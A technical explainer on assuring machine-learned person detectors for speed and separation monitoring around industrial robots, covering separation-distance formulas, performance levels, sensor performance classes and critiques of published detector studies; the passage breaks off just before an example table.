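# Assurance of machine-learned human detection for separation monitoring in collaborative robot cells

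## What is separation monitoring, and why use a learned person detector for it?

Speed and separation monitoring is a method of protecting people who work near an industrial robot. Sensors measure how far away people are, and the control system slows or stops the robot whenever the distance falls below a required minimum. Factories use it where a fence would get in the way, such as at stations where a worker loads parts every few minutes or where driverless vehicles deliver material. The usual sensors are laser scanners, which register anything that enters a zone on the floor. Researchers and manufacturers are now also trying neural networks, trained on example data to recognise people. A network can supply information that a scanner cannot, but it can also overlook a person standing in plain view. Assurance here means showing with evidence that a cell is safe enough before anyone relies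 on it.

### Cells with and without a fence

A conventional robot arm runs through a stored sequence of movements even if someone is in the way, so traditional cells keep people out. A fence surrounds the arm, an interlock switch stops the robot when the gate opens, and a light curtain (a row of parallel light beams) covers any gap that parts pass through. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes an accident in which a worker entered a cell during automatic operation and the rear of the arm pinned the worker against a post. One possible cause it lists is a perimeter that a person could cross without stopping the robot.

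A robot cell can operate without a fence. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the robot standard uses the term for any robot application with safeguards that protect people, and those safeguards may be scanners. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two production cells in which a horizontally mounted laser scanner monitors two nested zones around the robot. When somebody enters the outer zone, the warning field, the robot slows down, and it slows further as the person gets closer. It stops when the person reaches the inner zone, the protective field. The protective field must extend at least as far as the protective separation distance, which is the smallest distance between person and robot at which the robot can still stop before contact. Standards give a formula for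 this distance, based on the speeds of the person and the robot and the time the system needs to react and brake.

There are three other ways of working beside a robot. Under monitored standstill, the robot stays still with its power on while a person is in its workspace. With hand guiding, the person steers the arm directly, and it moves only while they press a control. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only with forces and pressures too low to injure them. Installations often combine the methods so that the robot runs fast while nobody is near and, when somebody approaches, slows to a speed at which contact would do no harm.

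The safety of a collaborative robot cell depends more on the application than on the arm. The final draft of the international standard for robot cells, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2024), avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the ground that engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. The example in its introduction is that a small hot metal bolt is more dangerous for a robot to carry than a large box of paper tissues.

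### From the sensor to the drives

A safety function is the whole chain that has to work to protect a person. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Functions Documents* list its elements for machines in general: a sensor or other input device, a logic device and an output device. In a robot cell, the logic device is the safety controller, and the output device acts on the robot's drives.

*A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes such a chain, built at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology around a seven-axis arm hanging from a rail. Two laser scanners faced each other about 5 m apart, 0.4 m above the floor. Software grouped their readings into legs and the legs into people, and estimated each person's position and speed. A second program fetched the robot's position, computed the distance from each moving object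 to four parts of the arm, and compared it with the required minimum. If the distance was too short, the program sent a stop command to the robot's controller, which processed it and ramped the speed down. Each of these steps takes time. A cell's response time is the worst-case time from a person entering the monitored space to the start of braking, and the robot and the person may be approaching each other throughout.

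In the testbed, a background task on the robot's ordinary controller paused the motion program when it received a command over an ordinary network connection. This was not a safe stop, which the safety-rated part of the robot's control system must command and supervise. Szabo and colleagues called the system unsuitable for real-world use because it lacked safety qualification. Much of the later research on detectors has the same limitation, so a robot that halts in a demonstration may be relying on software that nobody has qualified for that purpose.

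Stops come in three categories, which Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, from a maker of light robot arms, matches to their uses.

| Category | What the robot does | Drive power | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Comes to rest without control | Off at once | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | Brakes under control | Off after the stop | Emergency-stop button |
| 2 | Brakes under control, then holds its position | Stays on; the safety system supervises the standstill | A person entering a protective field |

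A category 2 stop suits separation monitoring because people come and go many times in a shift. Keeping the power on lets the robot resume quickly and reduces wear on the switching hardware. The robot may also restart by itself once the space is empty, so the sensor must keep detecting a person who is already inside. OSHA's manual describes an accident involving such a restart. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a photobeam while the cell was in automatic mode, the clean sensor then signaled the robot to resume, and the robot struck the worker.

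Engineers grade a safety function by its performance level (PL), a scale in the standard ISO 13849-1 that runs from a, the lowest, to e, the highest. The level depends mainly on the rate of dangerous failures per hour (PFH), which is how often, on average, the function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected. Faults that only stop the robot do not count. The grade applies to the whole chain, so a very dependable robot cannot make up for an unreliable sensor. TÜV Rheinland, a testing body, has certified the safety functions of Universal Robots' arms at PL d, with two independent channels that monitor each other so that a single fault cannot disable the function. The robot standard used to require PL d for nearly all safety functions. According to the interview in *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), from the safety-sensor maker SICK, the current edition sets the level for each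 function according to its risk.

### What scanners and light curtains cannot tell apart

A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, and a light curtain reacts when something interrupts its beams. Neither has to recognise what it detects, which is their main advantage as safety devices. A worker who crouches, carries a box or wears an unusual coat reflects a laser much as any other worker does.

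These scanners have blind spots. Those in the NIST testbed swept a single horizontal plane at about knee height, so they detected only legs. One person could hide another from the beam. The software also ignored the places where it had recorded fixed objects, so if somebody moved such an object, a person could enter undetected through the space it had occupied. But all of these gaps follow from geometry, so an engineer can work them out from a floor plan and allow for them.

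Neural networks have drawn interest because conventional sensors detect objects without identifying them. In *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) explain that the monitored zone on a shop floor often reaches into the driveways, so the robot usually slows or stops for a passing automated vehicle as it would for a worker. They propose a shorter required distance for vehicles and estimate that, with the robot moving at 2.5 m/s, leaving out the allowance for an approaching person would cut the distance from 3.5 m to 1.5 m. This is an upper bound on the reduction because it also ignores the vehicle's own motion.

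Engineers already have ways around the problem for vehicles. One is muting, or switching a protective device off for part of the cycle so that goods can pass. IPEsearch's *Safer alternatives to muting* describes a more cautious method, in which every interruption of the light curtain stops the machine, and induction loops in the floor allow an automatic restart only after the forklift has left in the expected sequence. Leuze, a sensor maker, offers a station whose scanners detect the outline of an arriving vehicle and cut it out of the protective field. These methods work because the vehicle has a known shape and arrives at a known place. The case for a neural network is therefore weaker at a fixed docking point than on an open floor with mixed traffic.

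A scanner also does not identify which part of the body is closest. That matters when a cell combines separation monitoring with force limiting, because the tolerable force differs between body regions, and contact with the face or throat should be prevented altogether. Integrators therefore tend to fix the robot's speed for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* proposes using deep learning to locate people in the shared space, so that the robot can run as fast as their actual position allows.

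### What a neural network reports

An object detector is a neural network that takes in a camera image and returns a list of detections. Each detection has a rectangular box around something in the image, a label for its object class (person, hand, robot, automated vehicle) and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The engineer chooses a confidence threshold, and the software ignores detections that score below it or handles them differently. A score of 0.8 can be read as a probability of 80% only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of detections with that score are correct. Confidence scores are different from "confidence information" in the IEC 62998 documents, which grade safety-related sensors into sensor performance classes matched to the performance levels. There, the term means safety-related information from the sensor about how far its present output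 can be relied on.

Separation monitoring needs the distance between a person and the robot, which a box around the person in an image does not give. Bajrami and colleagues use a network that marks up to 18 points on each body, such as shoulders and knees. A depth camera measures the distance to each point, and the software projects the result onto the floor plan. A second network judges whether the person is working at the cell or just walking past, because a detector that only separates people from vehicles would still cause needless stops for passers-by.

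Their system stays outside the safety function. It watched two cells over several shifts and proposed a better size for the scanner's protective field, which a safety engineer then reviewed. In one cell the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average. The 9% is an indication at best, because it comes from only two cells and confidentiality agreements keep some of the data private. It is more telling that the companies allowed the installation only because an error by the network could lead to a bad recommendation but could not affect the protective equipment.

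Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, used a learned network to control a two-armed robot's speed on a live electric-motor line at the Korean robot maker Neuromeka. The network used 3D measurements from a laser sensor to predict which parts of the workspace contained an obstacle. The robot slowed when something entered one zone and stopped when it entered a nearer one. It ran without a fence for 5 hours 10 minutes and made 108 motors while workers came and went. Like a safety scanner, the network detected any foreign object rather than people specifically. The run is weak evidence of safety. A worker came to load or unload every 12 to 15 minutes, or roughly two dozen times in all, and a system that fails one time in twenty could succeed on every one of those approaches.

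### What each error costs

A detector can make two basic kinds of error. It can fail to report a person who is present (a missed detection) or report a person who is not there (a false alarm). A labelling error counts as one or the other depending on the cell's design. If the cell lets vehicles come closer than people, for example, labelling a worker as a vehicle is in effect a missed detection.

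A false alarm slows production because the robot has to brake, wait, restart and get back up to speed, a loss that Bajrami and colleagues measure in seconds of cycle time. A missed detection can lead to someone losing a hand, but only if it coincides with a demand, an occasion on which the safety function is needed, such as a person walking towards a moving arm. A miss causes no injury if the person is not heading for the robot or the robot is moving slowly enough to do no harm. Because an injury is so much worse than lost cycle time, designers accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, which they can do by lowering the detector's confidence threshold.

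There is a limit to how readily a detector should stop the robot, because frequent unnecessary stops give people a reason to tamper with the safeguard. They may end up bypassing it, which would leave them unprotected. The SICK interview lists removing this incentive as one benefit of better protection.

Himmelsbach and colleagues tested thermal cameras with software that classed an object as human if the warmest point in view exceeded 24 °C. They note that a vehicle with a hot motor would pass for a person, which would reduce efficiency but endanger no one. With the wide-angle camera, however, a person 2.5 m or more away gave readings in the same range as an empty room, so a rule of this kind could also mistake a person for a machine and shorten the required distance when it should not.

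This problem is worse for a learned detector, because it outputs the same empty list when it misses someone as when the floor is clear, and no component has broken. Miss rates therefore do not fit well with PFH, which engineers traditionally calculate from the rates of random hardware failures. A network that has never learned to recognise a crouching person will miss that person every time the same conditions recur, and a second channel running the same network on the same image would repeat this systematic failure. How often the failure endangers someone depends on how often people crouch near the robot, so any claim about a detector must state its operating conditions, meaning the range of people, clothing, poses, lighting and layouts for which its makers have tested it.

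## How far from the robot must a person be detected?

A detector has to find people before they come closer to the robot than the protective separation distance. ISO published the usual formula for this distance in 2016, in its technical specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Most of that specification is now part of the standard for robot cells, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which has a binding annex on the separation distance.

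### The terms of the formula

Sh is the distance the person walks during the robot's response time and stopping time. Sr is the distance the robot travels at its normal speed during the response time, and Ss is the distance it travels while braking. C is how far a part of the body can get past the sensor before the sensor reacts, for example a hand between two beams of a light curtain. Zd and Zr are allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The sum of these terms is the distance for the worst case, in which the person and the robot move straight toward each other.

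The person's speed comes from the current edition of ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2024), which covers where to place safeguards on machines of all kinds. Engineers use 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2.0 m/s for a moving hand or arm. These values do not cover running, jumping or falling, and the standard applies only to people aged 14 and over. Where the robot standard and ISO 13855 differ, the robot standard takes precedence.

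ISO 13855 and the robot formula define response time differently, and confusing the two definitions can be dangerous. The "overall system response time" in ISO 13855 runs until the machine has reached its safe state, so it includes braking, while the response time in the robot formula ends when braking starts. Using the shorter time in the ISO 13855 formula leaves out the distance a person walks while the robot brakes, which is 0.64 m in the example below.

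### An example cell

In this example, a robot moves at 1.0 m/s, brakes steadily and stops in 0.40 s. A camera and a neural network need 0.37 s to detect a person and start the braking. The person's measured position can be wrong by 0.40 m and the robot's by 0.01 m.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | The person's walk during response and braking | 1.6 m/s × (0.37 s + 0.40 s) | 1.23 m |
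| Sr | The robot's travel during the response time | 1.0 m/s × 0.37 s | 0.37 m |
| Ss | The robot's travel while braking | half of 1.0 m/s × 0.40 s | 0.20 m |
| Zd | Error in the person's position | measured | 0.40 m |
| Zr | Error in the robot's position | measured | 0.01 m |
| Total without C | | | 2.21 m |

The detector accounts for most of this distance. Its response time contributes 0.96 m, because the person and robot together close the gap at 2.6 m/s, and its position error adds another 0.40 m. Each extra tenth of a second of response time adds 0.26 m, so a design that requires a detection in several camera frames before it reports a person needs more floor space.

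The distance protects only people who behave as the standard assumes. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover about 1.1 m more than a walker in 0.77 s and would reach the robot before it stopped.

### Allowing for an outstretched arm

The 2.21 m does not yet include C, which depends on how small an object the sensor can detect. For light curtains with a fine grid of beams, the traditional rule is C = 8 × (d − 14), in millimetres, where d is the diameter of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. C is therefore zero for a curtain that detects objects of 14 mm, roughly the thickness of a finger, and 128 mm for one that detects objects of 30 mm, roughly the thickness of a hand. Coarser devices may not react until a whole arm has passed through, so the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 set C at 850 mm for them.

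The 2024 edition renames this allowance the reaching distance and sorts devices into narrower bands, with limits at 40, 55 and 120 mm. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, a trade publication, an engineer must now consider whether a person could reach over, through or under the protective field.

A neural network has no value of d. Manufacturers of light curtains establish d with a test piece of known size, and the curtain will react to any object at least that large. A network reacts to things that look like the people in its training data. It may recognise a whole person at 5 m but draw its box around only the torso, or it may miss an arm reaching out from behind a cabinet. A cautious engineer would treat a whole-body detector like a coarse device and add 0.85 m, which brings the required distance in the example cell to 3.06 m. Around a single point, the floor area to be kept clear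 then grows from about 15 m² to 29 m².

A network that located hands and arms reliably would justify a smaller allowance. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, leave C out altogether. They argue that one pixel of their depth camera covers 8.5 mm by 6.5 mm at a distance of 4 m, and that ISO 13855 allows engineers to ignore contributions below 14 mm. But pixel size is a property of the camera, and a person is detected only if the network also recognises what the camera shows. In their own tests the networks often missed arms.

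### Four networks on one robot

Bricher and Müller compared four kinds of network. Whole-body recognition draws a box around each person, and whole-body segmentation marks the person's outline pixel by pixel. Pose estimation marks joints such as elbows and knees. Body-part segmentation outlines each body part separately. The depth camera measured the distance to the marked points. The software enclosed the robot arm in an imaginary box, recalculated as the arm moved, and measured the gap between this box and the marked points.

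If the gap was too small, the robot slowed down but did not stop. A safety controller passed on the new speed limit, which depended on the body part. The researchers had driven the robot, a KUKA LBR iiwa, against a force gauge to find speeds at which contact would stay within the limits of ISO/TS 15066. These speeds ranged from 50 mm/s for the head and lower legs to 200 mm/s for the thighs. Their system combined separation monitoring with power and force limiting.

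To measure latency, Bricher and Müller had the robot's controller switch on a light bulb in view of the camera and timed how long it took until the robot had slowed down. They ran this test for 300 s per network. The latency is longest when the bulb lights up just after the camera has taken a picture, because the system must finish processing that image before it can start on one that shows the light, so most of the processing happens twice. To measure position errors, they attached 25 markers to one person and used a motion-capture system to record the person standing, sitting, walking sideways, gesturing and lifting a box. Each of these measurements lasted three minutes and produced about 1,000 samples.

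The table shows their results, together with the distance that the robot in the example cell would need with each network.

| Network | Worst latency | Depth error | Failed detections | Distance in the example cell, without C | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-body recognition | 370 ms | 0.40 m | 7% while lifting a box | 2.21 m | 24.8 s |
| Whole-body segmentation | 559 ms | 0.33 m | 0% in all tests | 2.64 m | 25.6 s |
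| Pose estimation | 305 ms | 0.21 m | 31% for an upper arm, standing at 2.5 m | 1.85 m | 22.8 s |
| Body-part segmentation | 812 ms | 0.15 m | 41% for a forearm, sitting at 5.5 m | 3.11 m | 22.8 s |

The distances are slightly too long because the measured latency already includes the time the robot took to slow down. In other respects they are too short. The 0.40 m for whole-body recognition is only the error in depth. The sideways error reached 0.77 m, which would raise the distance from 2.21 m to about 2.6 m. Bricher and Müller attribute most of the sideways error to how they measured it, because the network picks the nearest point of the body, which may not be at the nearest marker. That is plausible, but an assessor would want evidence.

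The error figures are also not worst cases, because Bricher and Müller derived them from average errors and standard deviations. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one reading in six would exceed the average plus one standard deviation. They also excluded measurements taken 6 m or more from the camera, where the depth error for some body parts was more than half a metre. The figures therefore hold only if the camera is close enough to the robot.

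Bricher and Müller counted a detection as failed only when the network reported nothing or the measured distance fell outside the range from 0.5 to 8 m, so a badly wrong position inside that range counted as a success. When the person sat 5.5 m away with arms stretched out, body-part segmentation missed the left forearm in 41% of the samples. Pose estimation missed it in 5%, but the position it gave was wrong by 1.7 m on average. Outstretched arms are the body parts most likely to reach the robot first, so these results are a reason to keep C.

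The cycle times come from a realistic task in which the robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs on the same block. Each method ran ten times. The cycle took 22.8 s with the best network, about 15% shorter than the 27.0 s with a laser scanner. With no sensor and the robot always at its slowest speed, it took 35.1 s. Part of the network's gain over the scanner came from identifying which part of the body was closest. The scanner cannot distinguish body parts, so the robot had to slow to 50 mm/s whenever somebody was near.

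Another part of the gain may come from distances that are too short. For Sr, Bricher and Müller counted only the 3 ms needed to read the robot's joint angles, or about 5 mm of travel. But the robot also moves while the network processes the image. At its top speed of 1.6 m/s, it could travel up to 0.5 m during the fastest network's latency and up to 1.3 m during the slowest network's.

They also left out the robot's stopping distance, Ss, because their robot only slows down. But with steady braking, slowing from 1.6 m/s to 0.2 m/s takes 98% of the distance needed for a full stop. ISO 13855 defines stopping distance as the distance the machine travels until it has reached the intended reduction in risk, and notes that the machine may still be moving at that point. By this definition, the distance the robot covers while slowing belongs in the calculation.

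Bricher and Müller call their work a feasibility study and acknowledge its main limits: one subject, one task, few repetitions, no statistical tests and a simplified comparison with existing equipment. They also say that such a system would need several cameras that check each other, a defined response to faults, and certification before anyone could use it in production. The experiment is good evidence that latency and position error differ greatly between networks, but weaker evidence for the time saved, which would probably shrink if the missing terms were included.

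### Why a more accurate network can be less safe

Body-part segmentation located people most precisely in these tests, but it would need the longest distance. Its position error is 0.25 m smaller than that of whole-body recognition, but it takes 0.44 s longer, during which the person and robot in the example cell approach each other by another 1.15 m. Enlarging the zone accordingly keeps the cell as safe as before but takes up more space. The danger is that an integrator later replaces the network in an existing cell with one that scores better on accuracy and leaves the zone at 2.21 m. If the new network has the same latency as body-part segmentation, the zone is then 0.9 m too small.

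The formula also has no term for a missed detection. It assumes that the system reacts within the response time. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) accounts for misses. It models the robot's gripper and a human hand as two spheres on a possible collision course and calculates the number of frames, m, that the detector can process before it is too late to react. If the detector finds the hand in each frame with a probability equal to its recall (the share of objects present that it finds), the chance of missing it in all m frames is (1 − recall)^m.

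A slower network processes fewer frames in the time available, and this can outweigh its better recall. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the object detector YOLOv7. The fastest took 30 ms per frame and had a recall of 89.0%, and the slowest took 49 ms and had 90.4%. If 150 ms are left to detect the hand, the fastest network can process four frames and has a 0.015% probability of missing the hand in all of them. The slowest can process three and has a 0.089% probability of missing it in all three, six times as high. Averaged over the dangerous situations that Zhang and colleagues defined, the probability of a collision was 0.46 for the fastest network and 0.55 for the slowest, although the slowest had the best accuracy scores.

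This result depends on the assumption that frames are independent, which favours the fast network. A network that misses a crouching person in one frame will very likely miss the same person 30 ms later. In the extreme case, a second frame adds nothing, and the network with better recall misses fewer people. Speed therefore helps with misses that vary from frame to frame, such as those caused by a blurred image, but does little to reduce systematic failures.

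The numbers themselves are of limited use for a robot cell. The images came from a general collection of videos, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the videos in which the detector found the object in at least half of the frames. They also assumed that hand and gripper approach each other at no more than 1 m/s, which is slower than a person walks.

Zhang and colleagues proposed saving time by searching only the area around the object's last detected position. For the slowest network, this cut the time per frame by 27% and the collision probability in dangerous situations by 11%, with a small loss of recall. Each of their videos contained only one object of the relevant kind. In a factory, a second person could enter outside the searched area, so a safety system would still have to search the whole image at regular intervals and use the longer time this takes in its distance calculation.

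### Fixed zones and continuously computed distances

Under ISO/TS 15066, the protective separation distance may be fixed or variable. Most cells use fixed zones. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula in the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z, where K is the person's speed, T is the overall response time including braking, DDS is the reaching distance and Z is a supplement. The formula omits the robot's own travel because the engineer measures S from the edge of the hazard zone, which includes all the space the moving parts can reach. In the example cell, the boundary would be beyond the arm's full reach by 1.23 m plus the allowances, even while the arm was working on the far side.

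A system that tracks both the person and the robot can continuously recalculate the required distance, which shrinks as the robot slows. Assuming constant braking force, the robot in the example cell needs 2.21 m at 1.0 m/s, 1.56 m at 0.5 m/s and 1.27 m at 0.25 m/s. Even near zero speed it needs 1.0 m to cover the position errors and the distance the person walks during the response time. Continuous calculation therefore helps less when the detector is slow or imprecise.

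The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has new rules for such dynamic distances, with separate calculations for known and unknown directions of approach. If the direction is unknown, the system has to allow for a person walking straight at the hazard. Someone walking past at a safe distance needs less room, but the system can only use a shorter distance if it estimates the person's direction reliably.

Published gains from continuous calculation are large, but they come from favourable conditions. Bajrami and colleagues cite a controller by Scalera and colleagues that cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed implementation of ISO/TS 15066, and by up to 26.5% compared with another dynamic method. That controller takes the person's position as given and was validated in simulation or on a laboratory arm making planned movements, so the results do not include the latency and errors of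 a camera system on a shop floor.

Bajrami and colleagues keep the zone fixed while the cell is running but size it according to how people actually use the floor. They point out that the smallest permissible zone is not always the most productive. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but people often walk into it, and each time the robot has to stop and restart. With a small zone, the robot stops less often but must either brake harder or move more slowly, and heavy robots often cannot brake harder without overloading the drives or the workpiece. In the example cell, making the zone 17% smaller with the same braking would lower the permitted speed from 1.0 to 0.72 m/s.

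The traffic around the cell determines which effect is stronger, and that traffic is unknown when the cell goes into service. Bajrami and colleagues therefore tested a list of possible zone sizes on the movements their camera had recorded. For each size, they counted the stops it would have caused, separately for people working at the cell and people passing by. They added the time lost through stops to the time lost through running below normal speed and recommended the size with the smallest total. In both cells they studied, workers spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered most of the remaining zone.

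Every size on the list satisfies the distance formula for its permitted speed. Occupancy data only help to choose among these sizes, so a visitor who approaches from a rarely used side has the same protection as anyone else. Low occupancy on one side does not justify making the zone there shorter than the formula requires.

Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any test customers beyond the two participating companies, partly because of concerns about data protection. The two companies were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, since any change requires a new risk assessment. In a survey of German system integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 66% expected safety-relevant data to help with risk assessment, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. They conclude that the method is most useful at the planning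 stage, before a company has settled on its zones.

They also considered letting the camera adjust the zone during operation. They expect this to be considerably harder, because the network would then be part of the safety function and the whole detection system would need a safety rating.

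## How reliable must detection be, and does this differ between people and other objects?

A network that controls whether the robot stops must meet the performance level of the safety function it belongs to. That level comes from a risk assessment of the installation. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* notes that such an assessment applies to one implementation of a robot system, even though some hazards, such as a collision with the arm, recur from cell to cell.

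### From a risk to a performance level

The risk graph in ISO 13849-1 is a small decision tree for finding the performance level (PL) that a hazard requires. The engineer judges whether the injury could be irreversible or fatal, how often people enter the danger zone, and whether they could realistically avoid the harm. The required level is PL a if the injury would be slight, people are rarely exposed, and they can easily avoid it. If an arm could crush a hand and workers approach it many times a shift, the required level is PL d when they have a fair chance of stepping back and PL e when the arm moves too fast for that.

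The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, which covers robot cells, required PL d, with a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function, unless a risk assessment justified another level. The 2025 edition sets the level function by function. This probably changes little for separation monitoring around a strong, fast arm, because the risk graph leads to d or e anyway. The required level may be lower for a light arm that could only bruise somebody.

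*PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from the sensor maker Keyence, lists the range of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) for each level. The last column below converts the upper limit of each range into years of continuous operation.

| Performance level | PFH | One dangerous failure at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | every 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | every 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | every 38 years |
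| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | every 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | every 1,140 years |

### Misses that a PFH calculation leaves out

The inputs in ISO/TR 13849-3, ISO's technical report on calculating PFH, include the time until a component fails, the share of faults that self-tests find, and faults that can disable both channels at once. None of the inputs covers whether a working sensor recognises a person. A camera with reliable electronics could therefore have a very low PFH even if its network misses one worker in ten.

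Gas detection has the same gap, since a working detector does not register a leak that drifts past it. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) describes a technical report from ISA, an automation society, that rates the coverage of the sensors separately from their probability of failure and then combines the two. If the detectors cover 90% of possible leaks, better electronics cannot raise the result above 90%.

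Hardware faults and misses also depend on traffic in different ways. A broken sensor stays broken until someone notices, so the next person to approach is unprotected whether that happens in a minute or an hour. A network can make a new error at every approach. The rate of dangerous misses is therefore:

dangerous misses per hour = demands per hour × probability of a miss per demand

PL d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If a person approaches once an hour, the network must therefore miss fewer than one approach in a million, and at 30 approaches an hour, fewer than one in 30 million. These limits assume that the controller and drives have no dangerous faults. If half of the total is reserved for such faults, the network's permitted miss rates are halved.

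A trained network always returns the same output for the same image, so its probability of failure depends on which images it receives in use. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) calculates this probability by adding up how often each input that the network gets wrong occurs. If a worker kneels at the fixture in one approach out of 50 and the network never recognises a kneeling person, the probability of a miss is at least 2% per demand, even if the network finds everybody who stands.

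Published detection rates usually refer to single images, so an engineer has to convert them into a rate per demand. Pai does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots of no-entry signs. The system confirms a sign only after detecting it in enough of 12 consecutive images, and the safety assessment allows a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the rule were 8 detections out of 12 and the errors were independent, the network could miss the sign in about 5% of images and still meet that limit. If every image of a sign failed for the same reason, the network could miss only 0.02% of signs.

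By the same conversion, ordinary detectors fall far short of PL d. Zhang and colleagues' fastest network would miss 0.015% of approaches if its errors were independent. At 30 demands an hour, that is a dangerous miss about every 230 hours, a rate over 4,000 times the limit for PL d. If the same cause hid the person in every image, the network would miss 11% of approaches, or more than three an hour. A network trained for one well-lit cell should do better, but its miss rate would have to be thousands of times lower to meet PL d.

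### Sensor performance classes

According to the 2026 draft of IEC 62998-1, the general standards for control systems give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect a specified object under particular environmental conditions. The IEC 62998 documents address this gap with sensor performance classes from A to F. Each class has a minimum decision probability, which is the probability that a decision such as "person present" is correct.

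Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, reproduce the values from the 2019 edition and propose using them for neural networks. They also give the formula behind the values, P > 1 − L/D, where P is the decision probability, L the upper PFH limit and D the number of demands per hour. This is the equation for dangerous misses rearranged, with 1 − P as the probability of a dangerous wrong decision. The last column shows the demand rate each value can support, calculated by dividing the PFH limit by the permitted error probability.

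| Sensor performance class | Matching level | Permitted probability of a wrong decision | Sufficient for up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PL a | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 demand a day |
| B | PL b | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 demand an hour |
| C | PL c | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 demand an hour |
| D | PL d | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 demands an hour |
| E | PL e | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 demands an hour |
| F | above PL e | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 demands an hour |

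Four demands an hour is roughly the rate at which workers approached the robot on the motor line that Kim and colleagues studied. The class value is not enough beside a busy aisle. At 30 demands an hour, a sensor that only just meets class D would produce 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous misses per hour, which is in the range of PL b. An integrator should therefore count the approaches and use the formula. IEC TS 62998-3, the companion document on algorithms, accepts either the table or the formula as the limit, and it covers algorithms that learn from training data.

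For a measured distance, the counterpart of decision probability is coverage probability, the probability that the true value lies within the stated tolerance. Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate it with a normal distribution, for which class D requires a tolerance of about five standard deviations. If a camera's position readings have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the allowance Zd in the distance formula then has to be about 0.5 m. This may be too little for a network, because its largest errors seldom follow a normal distribution. For example, a network that takes the depth reading from the wall behind a person can get the person's position wrong by metres.

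The 2026 draft also limits how often the environment may cause a loss of detection, which is a failure to detect something within the manufacturer's stated limits of use. A detection that arrives after the stated response time also counts as a dangerous failure. For a camera, environmental causes could include low sun through a loading door or dust on the lens. Such losses behave more like hardware faults than ordinary misses, because a dirty lens can affect every approach until someone cleans it. The relevant figures are how often the lens gets dirty and how quickly the system detects the dirt.

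Standards give manufacturers limited help in specifying these conditions. *Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors* notes that IEC 62998-1 refers to the IEC 60721 series for outdoor conditions. That series gives an extreme rainfall rate of 6 mm per minute but no drop sizes or visibility, because it is meant to ensure that products withstand the weather. The manufacturer of a camera for a cell near an open gate therefore has to determine separately how rain affects the image.

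### When a person is labelled as something else

Mistaking a person for a vehicle is in effect a missed detection, whereas the opposite error only causes a needless stop. Mistaking a person for the robot is just as dangerous. The software has to remove the robot's arm from the scene so that the arm does not trigger stops, and it will also remove a worker's forearm if the network labels it as robot. This confusion is most likely when a hand is beside the gripper and overlaps it in the image, which is also when the worker has the least time to escape.

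In the distance formula, Himmelsbach and colleagues multiply Sh, the distance the person walks, by a factor T that is 1 for a human and 0 for anything else. They also suggest that T could be the probability that the object is human. In the example cell, an object with a 10% probability of being human would need only 1.10 m of separation instead of 2.21 m. But if the object is a person, that person still walks the full 1.23 m while the robot reacts and brakes. T should therefore stay at 1 unless the probability of a person is low enough to meet the limit for the sensor's class.

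They also considered using a pressure-sensitive floor to tell people from vehicles by weight. They estimated that a laden worker puts up to 60 kg on each foot. The wheel of a light vehicle may carry only 50 kg, so the ranges overlap. The overlap is larger for a walking worker, who puts the whole 120 kg on one foot at a time.

IEC TS 62998-3 allows an algorithm to ignore certain objects to keep the machine running, as long as this does not lead to a dangerous failure. In practice, the share of people the network labels as vehicles and the share it does not report at all must together stay within a single limit.

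Many detectors give people no priority over other objects. *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla, 2025) uses a network with 80 object classes and labels each detection with the highest-scoring class. A worker carrying a suitcase could score 0.70 as a person and 0.72 as a suitcase, and the system would then ignore the detection. A safer rule would report a person whenever the "person" score is high enough, whatever the other scores are.

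### Why average scores hide dangerous errors

The table shows invented results for two detectors on the same test, with 1,000 people, 4,000 vehicles and 5,000 views of a robot.

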